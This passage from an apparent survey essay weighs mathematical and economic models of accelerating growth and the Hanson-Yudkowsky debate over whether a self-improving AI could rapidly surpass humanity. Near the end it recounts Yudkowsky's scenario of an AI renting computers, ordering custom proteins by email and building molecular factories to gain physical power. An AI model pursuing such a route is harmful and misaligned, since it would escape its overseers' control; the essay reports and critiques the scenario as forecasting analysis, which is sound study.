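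The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for where the boundary lies. Let the rate of change of X be any function f(X) that stays positive. A small rise dX then takes a time of dX / f(X), and the time needed to climb from X₀ all the way to infinity is

t* = ∫ dX / f(X), taken from X₀ to infinity.

X has a finite-time singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For f(X) = g × X^φ with φ above 1, the integral gives the same date as the formula above. For f(X) = X × log X, the time needed to reach level X grows like log(log X). This has no limit, but it rises so slowly that it is only about 5.4 when X is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. For f(X) = X × (log X)², the remaining time from level X is 1/log X, which is finite.

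Counting in doublings gives the same boundary. Under a power law with φ above 1, every doubling of X multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so the doubling times shrink geometrically and have a finite sum. Under X × log X, every doubling adds the same amount to the growth rate, as in the earlier example where each doubling added one percentage point. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum has no limit. Squaring the logarithm makes them shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, whose sum is finite.

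Only a narrow range of growth rates is faster than exponential without producing a singularity. A rate of X^1.001 produces one, but X × log X, which is smaller once X is large enough, does not. Ord shows that multiplying X × log X by log(log X) gives triple exponential growth, and multiplying again by log(log(log X)) gives quadruple exponential growth, still without a singularity. Raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

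A growth exponent picked at random would never land in this band, but Ord thinks the equation could arise if its two factors had different sources. For example, the X might come from the number of AI researchers, and the log X from the slight benefit each researcher gets from the ideas of all the others. He concedes that duplicated work or ideas that become harder to find could easily push growth out of the band. Multiplying by X^(−0.01) would be enough to make growth eventually slower than exponential. Ord argues that the band is much wider in models where improvement comes in separate rounds that each take time.

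If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a forecaster who knew only the power-law equation would infer a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite at every date. No finite stretch of data can settle whether growth leads to a singularity, because Ord's integral runs over all higher levels of X, including those nobody has observed, so a forecaster has to assume how the curve continues. For most practical purposes, though, it matters more whether capability rises a thousandfold within a few years than whether the equation has a singularity. A double exponential can easily produce such a rise.

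### The objection from infinity

Hakenes and Irmen follow the economist Robert Solow in rejecting any equation with φ above 1, because it implies infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. They apply a similar test to the past. With φ below 1, running the equation backwards brings knowledge to zero at a finite date, which is 40 years before the start in the table's φ = 0.5 example. They consider this implausible too, so only φ = 1 passes both tests.

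Sandberg takes them to conclude that only exponential growth is possible. Their own conclusion is less favourable to exponential growth, which requires φ to be exactly 1 and fails the test for the past even then once they add a steadily growing population. They end by admitting that finding the right equation "may not be an easy task". Their result makes the objection a weaker reason to single out models with singularities, because rejecting every equation with an absurd limit would rule out almost all the growth equations they examine, including the ones with diminishing returns.

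Sandberg replies that no one has to assume a simplified model holds forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as marking the limits of those theories. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, similarly describe singularities as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Solomonoff had already said that his equations would break down near the infinite point.

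In the φ = 1.5 example, X has grown a millionfold by the time about two weeks of the 40 years remain. If a physical limit stopped growth soon after that, X would never reach infinity, but the equation would still have been accurate for almost the whole period and over an enormous range of capability. Ord adds that such a model would count as a success if it predicted that range better than an exponential did and explained why growth was so fast.

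The reply does not show that growth will follow the curve for that long. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked around 1970, so the curve stopped fitting more than half a century before that date. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects this to be typical, with frictions usually bending hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve far short of the singularity. A forecaster who uses such an equation therefore needs a separate argument about when limits will set in. Without one, any departure from the curve could be mistaken for the predicted change of regime.

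A model of city growth in Sandberg's survey includes such a limit. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, which gives an exponent above 1 and a singularity if resources are plentiful enough. The model's creators argue that resources would run short first and growth would turn into collapse. A major innovation can relax the constraint and restart growth, but each new cycle is shorter than the last, so a city must innovate ever faster to keep avoiding collapse.

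Some quantities can also become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before making a mistake. If its error rate falls to zero on a certain date, this average becomes infinite, but the machine has only become perfectly reliable at a particular kind of task. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity like this that comes from the choice of measure.

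However, a singularity can remain after a change of scale. If X goes to infinity at a certain date, so does log X, whereas an exponential becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. So the problem Chalmers acknowledged, that percentage gains in intelligence depend on the scale, affects claims about acceleration more than claims about singularities.

### Sandberg's findings

Sandberg says his "most solid finding" is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. Several weaker feedbacks can combine to produce those returns. In one model he describes, population is fixed, and the rate of invention depends on existing technology to the power θ and on capital, such as machines and buildings, to the power β. Technology raises output, and people invest part of that output in more capital. If θ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, neither feedback is strong enough to produce a singularity alone,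 but together they do, because the two powers add up to more than 1.

Sandberg's finding gives little indication of when a singularity would occur. With an exponent of 1.1, the singularity is 200 years away for a technology growing at 5% a year, and ten years away for one growing at 100% a year. Small increasing returns are therefore alarming mainly in a field that already grows quickly. The finding is also conditional on increasing returns, and it doesn't establish whether AI research has them.

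Sandberg also concludes that extremely rapid growth is likely if skilled minds, whether AI systems or simulated human brains, become cheap to copy. He bases this on growth models in which the economy produces its own technology and on Hanson's models of machine labour. Solomonoff had earlier pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine might cost a great deal, but that the next would cost little because its owners could copy the first machine's memory. Training another human scientist takes decades, whereas the number of copies would be limited mainly by the cost of hardware. Like Hanson's economic singularity, Sandberg's conclusion does not require machines smarter than people, so it bears only indirectly on Good's thesis.

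On Good's thesis itself, Sandberg found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Solomonoff's equations track the number of researchers, Moravec's the speed of computers and Kurzweil's the stock of knowledge. None of them has a term for how clever a machine is or how much cleverer a machine it could design. Solomonoff came closest in an afterthought that he never put into his equations, arguing that one large machine would be far more productive than many separate minds with the same total computing power, because its parts could share everything they knew. Sandberg thought building such a model might be both the most important and the hardest problem in the field, since it seems to require an understanding of superhuman minds, or at least some bound on their abilities.

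In 2026, Ord still finds an "important gap" there. Recent models often measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, so better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers without making each one more intelligent. He calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. In his view, such models give roughly a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive. The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of how much each efficiency improvement helps produce the next.

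## What past economic growth can and cannot settle

An exponent above 1 makes growth accelerate, but an equation cannot show whether any real process has one. The human economy is our longest record of growth that feeds on itself. Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings must have taken thousands of years. Researchers disagree about whether this speedup follows a single accelerating curve and whether we can learn anything about machines from it.

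### More people, more ideas, more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, gives the best-known explanation of the speedup, which combines two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that people multiply until income per head falls back to a fixed level, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. The second is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people.

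Let A be the level of technology and p the population, with the amount of land fixed. Output is A × p^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per head is therefore A × p^(α − 1). If income per head stays constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, which is three times as fast when α is 2/3. Since technology grows at the rate g × p,

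growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α).

Doubling the population, p, doubles its percentage growth rate. The rate of change of p is therefore proportional to p², so p becomes infinite in a finite time (a finite-time singularity).

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people went with population growth about 0.524 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.026. The fitted line also passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. Multiplying population by this coefficient gives the last column below, while the third column shows average yearly growth from each date to the next estimate:

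| Year | Population (billions) | Measured growth | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 0.004 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 0.17 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 0.425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 0.9 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The line roughly tracks growth across a range of several hundredfold, then overshoots in the 1980s. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of population estimates.

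Kremer also looked for evidence outside the world totals. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. The model predicts that larger regions, which began with more people, would develop faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and fire-making, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that if technology had nothing to do with population, the four regions still inhabited would rank in order of size on technology only one time in 24.

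This is good evidence that larger populations invent more, though the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. It is weaker evidence for the exact equation. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needs a coefficient about six times the one he got from the world totals. Even with that coefficient, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, but his sources give 0.36.

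Kremer also estimated how much of the feedback ran through people. He modeled the rate of invention as proportional to population raised to one power times existing technology raised to another. Using the long-run record and modern growth rates, he estimated these exponents at about 1.2 for population and 0.4 for technology. If population is fixed, only the 0.4 applies, and technology's percentage growth rate gradually falls. But if population rises with the cube of technology, as it does when α is 2/3, the combined exponent is 0.4 + 3 × 1.2 = 4, and growth accelerates. On these figures, technology accelerated because it supported more people, and therefore more inventors.

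### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers had found nearly the same relation without any economic theory. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that most animals compete more as they become more numerous, whereas people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve

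population = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99.

Von Foerster and colleagues put the date in late 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years. They presumably chose Friday the 13th as a joke, but they were serious about the fit. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. They said the same method would have let Charlemagne predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

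The growth rate fell below the curve before population did. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The curve required about 2.4% in the mid-1980s, when Kremer's figures show 1.8%. Population took longer to fall below the curve because it had been above it. In 1990 it was 5.33 billion, compared with 5.03 billion on the curve, and it was still above the curve in 1994, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. After that, it quickly fell behind. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, 27 billion for 2020 and 179 billion for a year before the doomsday date, but there were a little over 8 billion when that date passed.

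By then the curve had been wrong for decades, so the uneventful day added almost no evidence. The curve's failure does show how little a close fit to past data guarantees. The 5.5-year margin reflected how far the estimates scattered around the curve, and was valid only if the curve continued to hold. It didn't allow for a change in how many children people wanted. The equation stopped working when population was growing at only about 2% a year, before growth had become extreme.

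Kremer's fuller model does include such a change. Population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually outpaces it and incomes rise. As people get richer, they have fewer children. The same feedback that produces hyperbolic growth therefore ends it. However, Kremer wrote more than two decades after population growth had peaked, so he did not predict the slowdown.

### Hanson's separate growth modes

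A different reading of history has no single curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats the past as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He used estimates of world output, extended back two million years, and combined three exponentials so that each transition could be sudden or gradual:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speedup over the previous mode |
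|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson's fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. It did better partly because it has more constants to adjust. In Hanson's fit, the transition to farming is sharp and the transition to industry is gradual. He suggests this is because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better industry also improved farming.

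Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to just over 9 days (dividing by 246) or 16 days (dividing by 144). An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow more than seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson gets about 15 days from a third comparison, between hunting and the earlier growth of animal brains, although he admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

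Two jumps are a tiny sample. If the logarithm of each speedup is a random draw from the same bell curve, the standard 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years. The range of 9 to 16 days is narrow because the two past speedups were similar, which could easily be a coincidence. The calculation also assumes that there will be another jump and that it will come from the same distribution.

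The ratios also depend on the choice of model. Hanson found that a simple sum of four exponentials fit almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. Its doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and the next could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. The 6.3-year figure is partly an extrapolation, because his preferred fit treats the industrial transition as still incomplete in 2000. Doubling every 6.3 years requires growth of nearly 12% a year, but world output grew by about 3.7% a year on average between 2000 and 2019.

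The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as much growth as the earlier modes did, the next would have begun in 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. A different way of counting gave 2067 or 2075. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which is fairer than giving a precise number of days. The modes do show that several thousand years of steady growth did not prevent a later speedup of more than a hundredfold.

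### Roodman's random histories

Hanson and von Foerster fitted smooth curves and treated wars, plagues and lucky inventions as errors around them. David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted a model in which such shocks affect later output. If a plague halves output in such a model, later growth starts from the lower level.

In Roodman's model, the typical growth rate of world output is proportional to output to the power B, and random shocks continually push output up or down. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is above 0, the growth rate tends to rise as output grows. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people each living on $400 a year) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. He estimated B at about 0.55, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55.

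He then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty, output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not exploded by AD 5000. When he started from the actual output of 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never explode was one in 10^69.

That last figure assumes the model is right. Roodman allowed for random shocks and for uncertainty about the constants, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. One sign that the form may be wrong is that a smooth curve with an exponent of 1.55 and a singularity in 2047 should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, well above the actual rate. The model predicts growth from the size of the economy and gives no special weight to recent growth rates.

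Roodman tested the form of the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell among its forecasts. In the fit to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and the four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles. This clustering suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a real break, and that growth has since become slower and steadier than the old pattern implies.

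Roodman (2020) presents *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* as an "outside view", a forecast from historical frequencies rather than from the details of the present case. He contrasts it with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He doesn't expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread. When he added exhaustible natural resources to a related model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge.

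### The reliability of the ancient figures

All these fits depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined where the estimates come from and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC are based on a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

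The apparent acceleration in early population growth depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then to 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be about 0.042% and 0.047%, and most of the acceleration would disappear. Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, concedes in a reply to Garfinkel that errors of this size are plausible and that the actual errors could be much larger.

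Garfinkel also found little evidence of hyperbolic growth in the estimates taken at face value. Using only data up to 1700, he tested whether the population growth rate rises with some power of population. The confidence interval for that power ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. A power of 0 means exponential growth, and Kremer's model requires a power of 1. Growth did rise around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend does.

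Roodman objects, in his reply to Garfinkel, that a power of exactly 1 is the wrong thing to test, because any power above 0 produces a singularity. He is right, so rejecting Kremer's equation does not rule out accelerating growth. But Garfinkel's interval for the power includes 0, and its upper end is just below Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. The data from before 1700 are therefore consistent with both steady growth and a fairly strong acceleration.

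Because the data are so poor, the dispute depends on what seemed plausible beforehand. Christiano argues that continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis, because a series of separate exponentials needs more adjustable constants. He also argues that separate exponentials fit the better data since 1500 badly. Garfinkel gives more weight to the differences between foraging, farming and industrial economies. Nomadic foragers could accumulate little capital, farmers depended on plants and animals for energy, and industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

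Christiano answers that a list of many changes doesn't explain a sudden jump unless something made them happen together. Garfinkel replies that they did happen at roughly the same time, whatever the reason, and calls population growth a fairly unsatisfying underlying cause. Both have little evidence beyond rough historical narratives. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, and a stronger conclusion would be hard to justify.

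Choosing between the two readings does little to settle whether growth will speed up again. Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes, but points out that Hanson's episodes also lead to an explosion if the pattern continues. Another speedup is unlikely only if industrialisation was the last such transition, and the growth data do not favour this third reading over the other two.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

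If a singularity were near, it might already show in modern statistics, which are far better than ancient ones. The economist William Nordhaus designed a set of tests for signs of one in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), where "singularity" means a sharp acceleration of economic growth caused by computing and artificial intelligence.

In an early version of his paper, Nordhaus says the key question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If computers replace workers easily enough, the economy comes to consist mostly of capital that can produce more capital. Productivity growth should then rise, and capital owners' share of income should approach 100%. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, reports that productivity growth was slowing instead. Nordhaus concluded from six such tests that a singularity was not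 near, meaning not before 2100.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence against the claim that computers had already set off an economic acceleration when he wrote. They are less informative about a date as distant as 2100. A singularity can come with little warning, as it does in Moravec's equations, and national accounts could easily miss its early stages. Any forecast from slow trends also assumes that the trends stay slow. Nordhaus circulated the first version of his paper in 2015 and published the last in 2021, so all his data predate ChatGPT.

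### Davidson's broken feedback

Modern growth is puzzling under any model in which growth accelerates. Income per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, and that rate has shown no upward trend. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) tries to explain both this steadiness and the earlier acceleration, and asks whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100.

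Davidson's explanation starts from Kremer's feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. He argues that falling birth rates broke the second link around 1880, so rising output made people richer but no longer more numerous. The number of researchers kept growing for other reasons, but ideas were also becoming harder to find. These two effects roughly balanced, so growth became steady.

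AI could restore the missing feedback from output to ideas if it could replace human workers well enough in both production and research. More output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, without the delay of waiting for children to be born and grow up.

Kremer's estimates give a rough idea of how strong the new link would need to be for growth to accelerate. If research depends on the number of researchers to the power 1.2 and on existing technology to the power 0.4, growth accelerates once a 1% improvement in technology adds more than 0.5% to the number of researchers. Under Malthusian conditions, a 1% improvement added 3%. An AI link could be much weaker than the old human one and still cause acceleration. But these exponents describe whole economies over long periods, and those for AI research may be quite different.

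Davidson offers two further arguments. First, many ordinary growth models, built to explain steady growth, predict explosive growth once capital can substitute for labour. Second, the growth rate has risen greatly in the past, so it would be strange to rule out another rise, even for someone who trusts no model.

For most of history, 3% annual growth would have been far outside anything yet observed, as 30% is now, so the lack of precedent doesn't rule out 30%. World output growth first exceeded 0.03% in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. But these figures also count against simple extrapolation. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had shortened in proportion, growth would have reached 30% around the middle of the twentieth century. More than seventy years later it still hasn't, so anyone who expects it has to explain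 why the trend broke. Falling birth rates are a plausible explanation, and they wouldn't apply to machines.

Other objections concern AI directly. Some tasks might resist automation and hold back the rest, and returns to research might diminish too quickly. Critics also note that no sector of the economy has shown explosive growth. Long-run growth data can't settle the first two objections, because nobody in the past could automate research. Davidson finds several of the objections partly convincing.

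Economists' forecasts provide some evidence against him. In the most thorough survey he could find, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per head would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. However, the survey showed them data only for the twentieth century, and did not mention advanced AI or ask about outcomes they considered very unlikely. They were also forecasting an average over many decades, which could stay low even if growth exploded near the end.

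Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will eventually mean fewer new researchers. The steady 2% growth that most forecasters extrapolate may therefore be the least stable part of the record, since it depended on the number of researchers growing much faster than the population can in future.

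### When the causes of growth change

A pattern in past data is reliable only while its causes stay the same. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that such patterns can fail when governments act on them. For example, inflation and unemployment had tended to move in opposite directions, but governments could not rely on higher inflation to lower unemployment, because people would come to expect the inflation and change their behaviour.

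Yudkowsky applies the Lucas critique to economic growth in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*. Human brains of roughly constant ability produced all the economic growth on record. If machines take over design work and improve their own abilities, one of the causes of that growth will have changed, and the old growth rates may not continue.

The critique applies equally to the claim that growth must stay near 2% because it has done so for 150 years and to the extrapolation of a hyperbola to 2047. Von Foerster's curve, for example, fitted the data as long as larger economies produced more children, then failed when that relation changed.

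A theory that sets past data aside also leaves little to check it against. People can invent plausible mechanisms for almost any future, and a mechanism that has never operated has never been tested. Roodman makes a related point in response to Garfinkel's suggestion that history is too complicated for a simple model. He notes that psychologists have found that forecasts often improve when people also consider how similar cases turned out, even if they ignore much of what makes the present case special.

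Both points are right, and together they favour testing the parts of a theory rather than extending a growth curve. Kremer did this in his island comparison by working out what his proposed mechanism for world population implied for places that had lost contact with one another. The equivalent for AI is to measure separate links in the feedback, such as how much additional research each improvement requires, and see whether they are strong enough.

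The long record of economic growth shows that 2% or 3% a year is not a natural constant, since growth was far slower for most of history. It also supports the principle that a technology can accelerate if it adds to the number of its own inventors. The record provides some evidence that another economic speedup is possible, but hardly any for a particular date or doubling time.

Past economic growth provides much less evidence about Good's thesis. That growth came from more people, with better tools and more accumulated knowledge, and never from designers who built more intelligent designers, so the data don't test Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

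## The dispute over returns on reinvested intelligence

Since past economic growth doesn't test Good's thesis, people debating it have looked for evidence in fossils, chess programs and the spread of inventions. Much of the argument took place in a 2008 blog debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reduces the dispute to a question about returns, namely how much more intelligence an AI gets if it uses a gain in intelligence to look for further gains. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is one possible answer.

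### Fermi's pile and the factor k

Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Adding uranium raises k, and inserting cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons, lowers it.

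When each neutron leads to an average of k more and k is below 1, every chain reaction dies out, but it still amplifies whatever started it. One stray neutron produces a chain of 1 + k + k² and so on, which totals 1/(1 − k). That is 2 neutrons when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Fermi had a rod pulled out in steps, so the neutron level rose after each early step and then levelled off. After the last step, with k at 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until he stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

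At that value, the reaction took about 1,155 generations of neutrons to double. Each generation lasted a tenth of a second on average, but only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth thus depends on how long each generation lasts as well as on k.

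Yudkowsky says he does not intend the pile as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, or even an agreed unit for measuring it. Yudkowsky uses k loosely to mean the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces, and describes three positions.

If k is below 1, self-improvement soon stalls. On this view, most problems get exponentially harder, so results grow only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that spends 1,000 units of work on itself gains 6.908 units. If it adds those to its effort, the result rises to 6.915 and barely changes after that. Optimizing compilers, which rewrite programs to run faster, stall in the same way. A compiler can speed itself up once, but the faster version applies the same optimizations, so a second pass achieves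 almost nothing.

If k is barely above 1, AI grows the way the economy does. Machines do a growing share of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up gradually until output doubles perhaps every few months. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, one AI could surpass everyone else, an outcome the debaters called "foom". In a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, Yudkowsky specified a timescale of weeks or hours, not years or decades. By 2013 he was less definite, writing that reaching superintelligence might take anything from seconds to years.

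### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky favours the third position and argues for it first from the fossil record. He puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each step up in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

Nobody can measure how large those two steps were, though. Competition among early humans also probably came to depend increasingly on intelligence, so selection for it may have been stronger in the later period, which could have hidden diminishing returns.

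Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population and, if it does, takes about 2 × ln(N) / s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes about 87,500 generations, a large part of the few hundred thousand since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. If the reproductive advantage of improvements to the brain had fallen that much, evolution would nearly have stopped producing them.

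This limits how far the reproductive benefits of intelligence can have fallen, but the gains in thinking ability may have fallen further. If people preferred even slightly cleverer mates, as Yudkowsky allows, tiny cognitive gains could have brought large reproductive rewards. An AI trying to improve its own code would not get this extra benefit.

The human brain grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though it uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a better neural design had let a smaller brain do the same work, and extra thinking had been worth little, brains should have shrunk. Yudkowsky infers that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. He also points out that brains grew only fourfold, which counts against the idea that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

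The inference indicates a direction but gives no value for k. When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky warned that brain growth does not directly show how intelligence scales with brain size. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than we do, so the benefits of size may have levelled off before modern times. Difficult births could be the reason, but Yudkowsky doubts that human heads are at the size limit imposed by birth.

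Hanson instead attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to people's ability to share knowledge, which lets discoveries accumulate rather than die with whoever made them. A species can start sharing knowledge only once, so if he is right, the gap is weak evidence of what further increases in intelligence would bring. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely started, since people have to explain skills slowly in words, whereas AIs could copy them whole. But he concedes that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. Both accounts are consistent with how much more humans have achieved than chimpanzees.

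### Feeding gains back into the designer

Yudkowsky next argues that an AI could reinvest its gains in a way people could not. Farmers, scientists and engineers reinvested theirs in tools, schools and larger populations, but nobody could use the profits from a steam engine to enlarge the inventor's brain or speed up its neurons. An AI could use better chips and algorithms to think better. Because human growth lacked this feedback, he also applies the Lucas critique to economic forecasts.

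*My Superintelligence Skepticism* objects that smarter creatures do not tend to make themselves even smarter, and that high-IQ adults typically stay as intelligent as they were. Yudkowsky has a good answer, which is that those adults cannot edit their brains. But the ability to edit a mind does not guarantee that the edits will improve it much. Hanson points out that the economy already contains many loops in which one improvement helps produce another, and growth has still not accelerated. Adding one more loop raises k by an unknown amount.

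Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that k was unlikely to be near 1. He expected a system whose output feeds into its own design to either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM" (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*), because steady progress would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. This argument would be persuasive if k were a fixed number drawn at random, but the amount of outside effort can adjust. Companies might add chips and staff as improvements become harder, just as rich economies kept their growth steady by adding researchers. Progress could then stay fairly steady for a long time without such a law.

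In the final step of his argument, Yudkowsky says that an AI would prefer investments with quick returns, such as rewriting its code or renting computers, to building chip factories. An investment that multiplies its stake by 1.001 each hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the owner can keep reinvesting, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in a year. It takes about 192 days to grow a hundredfold, which requires about 4,600 rounds in a row without the gains running out. Yudkowsky accepts that improvements to code must reach a limit somewhere. The dispute is over whether the AI would be far beyond people by then, which the compound interest calculation doesn't show.

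Yudkowsky expects an AI to be able to do a lot with rented hardware because he thinks humanity uses its brainpower badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an online game against a team that more than 50,000 people joined, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. If thousands of brains together can lose to one, an AI may need far less than humanity's total computing power to overtake it. But Yudkowsky says in a footnote that this evidence is substantially weaker because Kasparov was apparently reading the other team's discussion forum during the game. AI progress since 2013 has also relied on very large increases in computing power, more than Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms would suggest.

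His scenario ends with the AI learning to predict how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins by email and using them to build molecular factories. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and no such factories followed. A general superintelligence could do much more with the same predictions, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but it makes protein folding a poor marker of when an AI gains power over the physical world.

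### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast, but he doubts that one small project could achieve it ahead of everyone else. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later view that the world economy may go through a transition lasting roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view of progress with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways, each the work of many people over decades.

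Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups could have had a better start on such a plan, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

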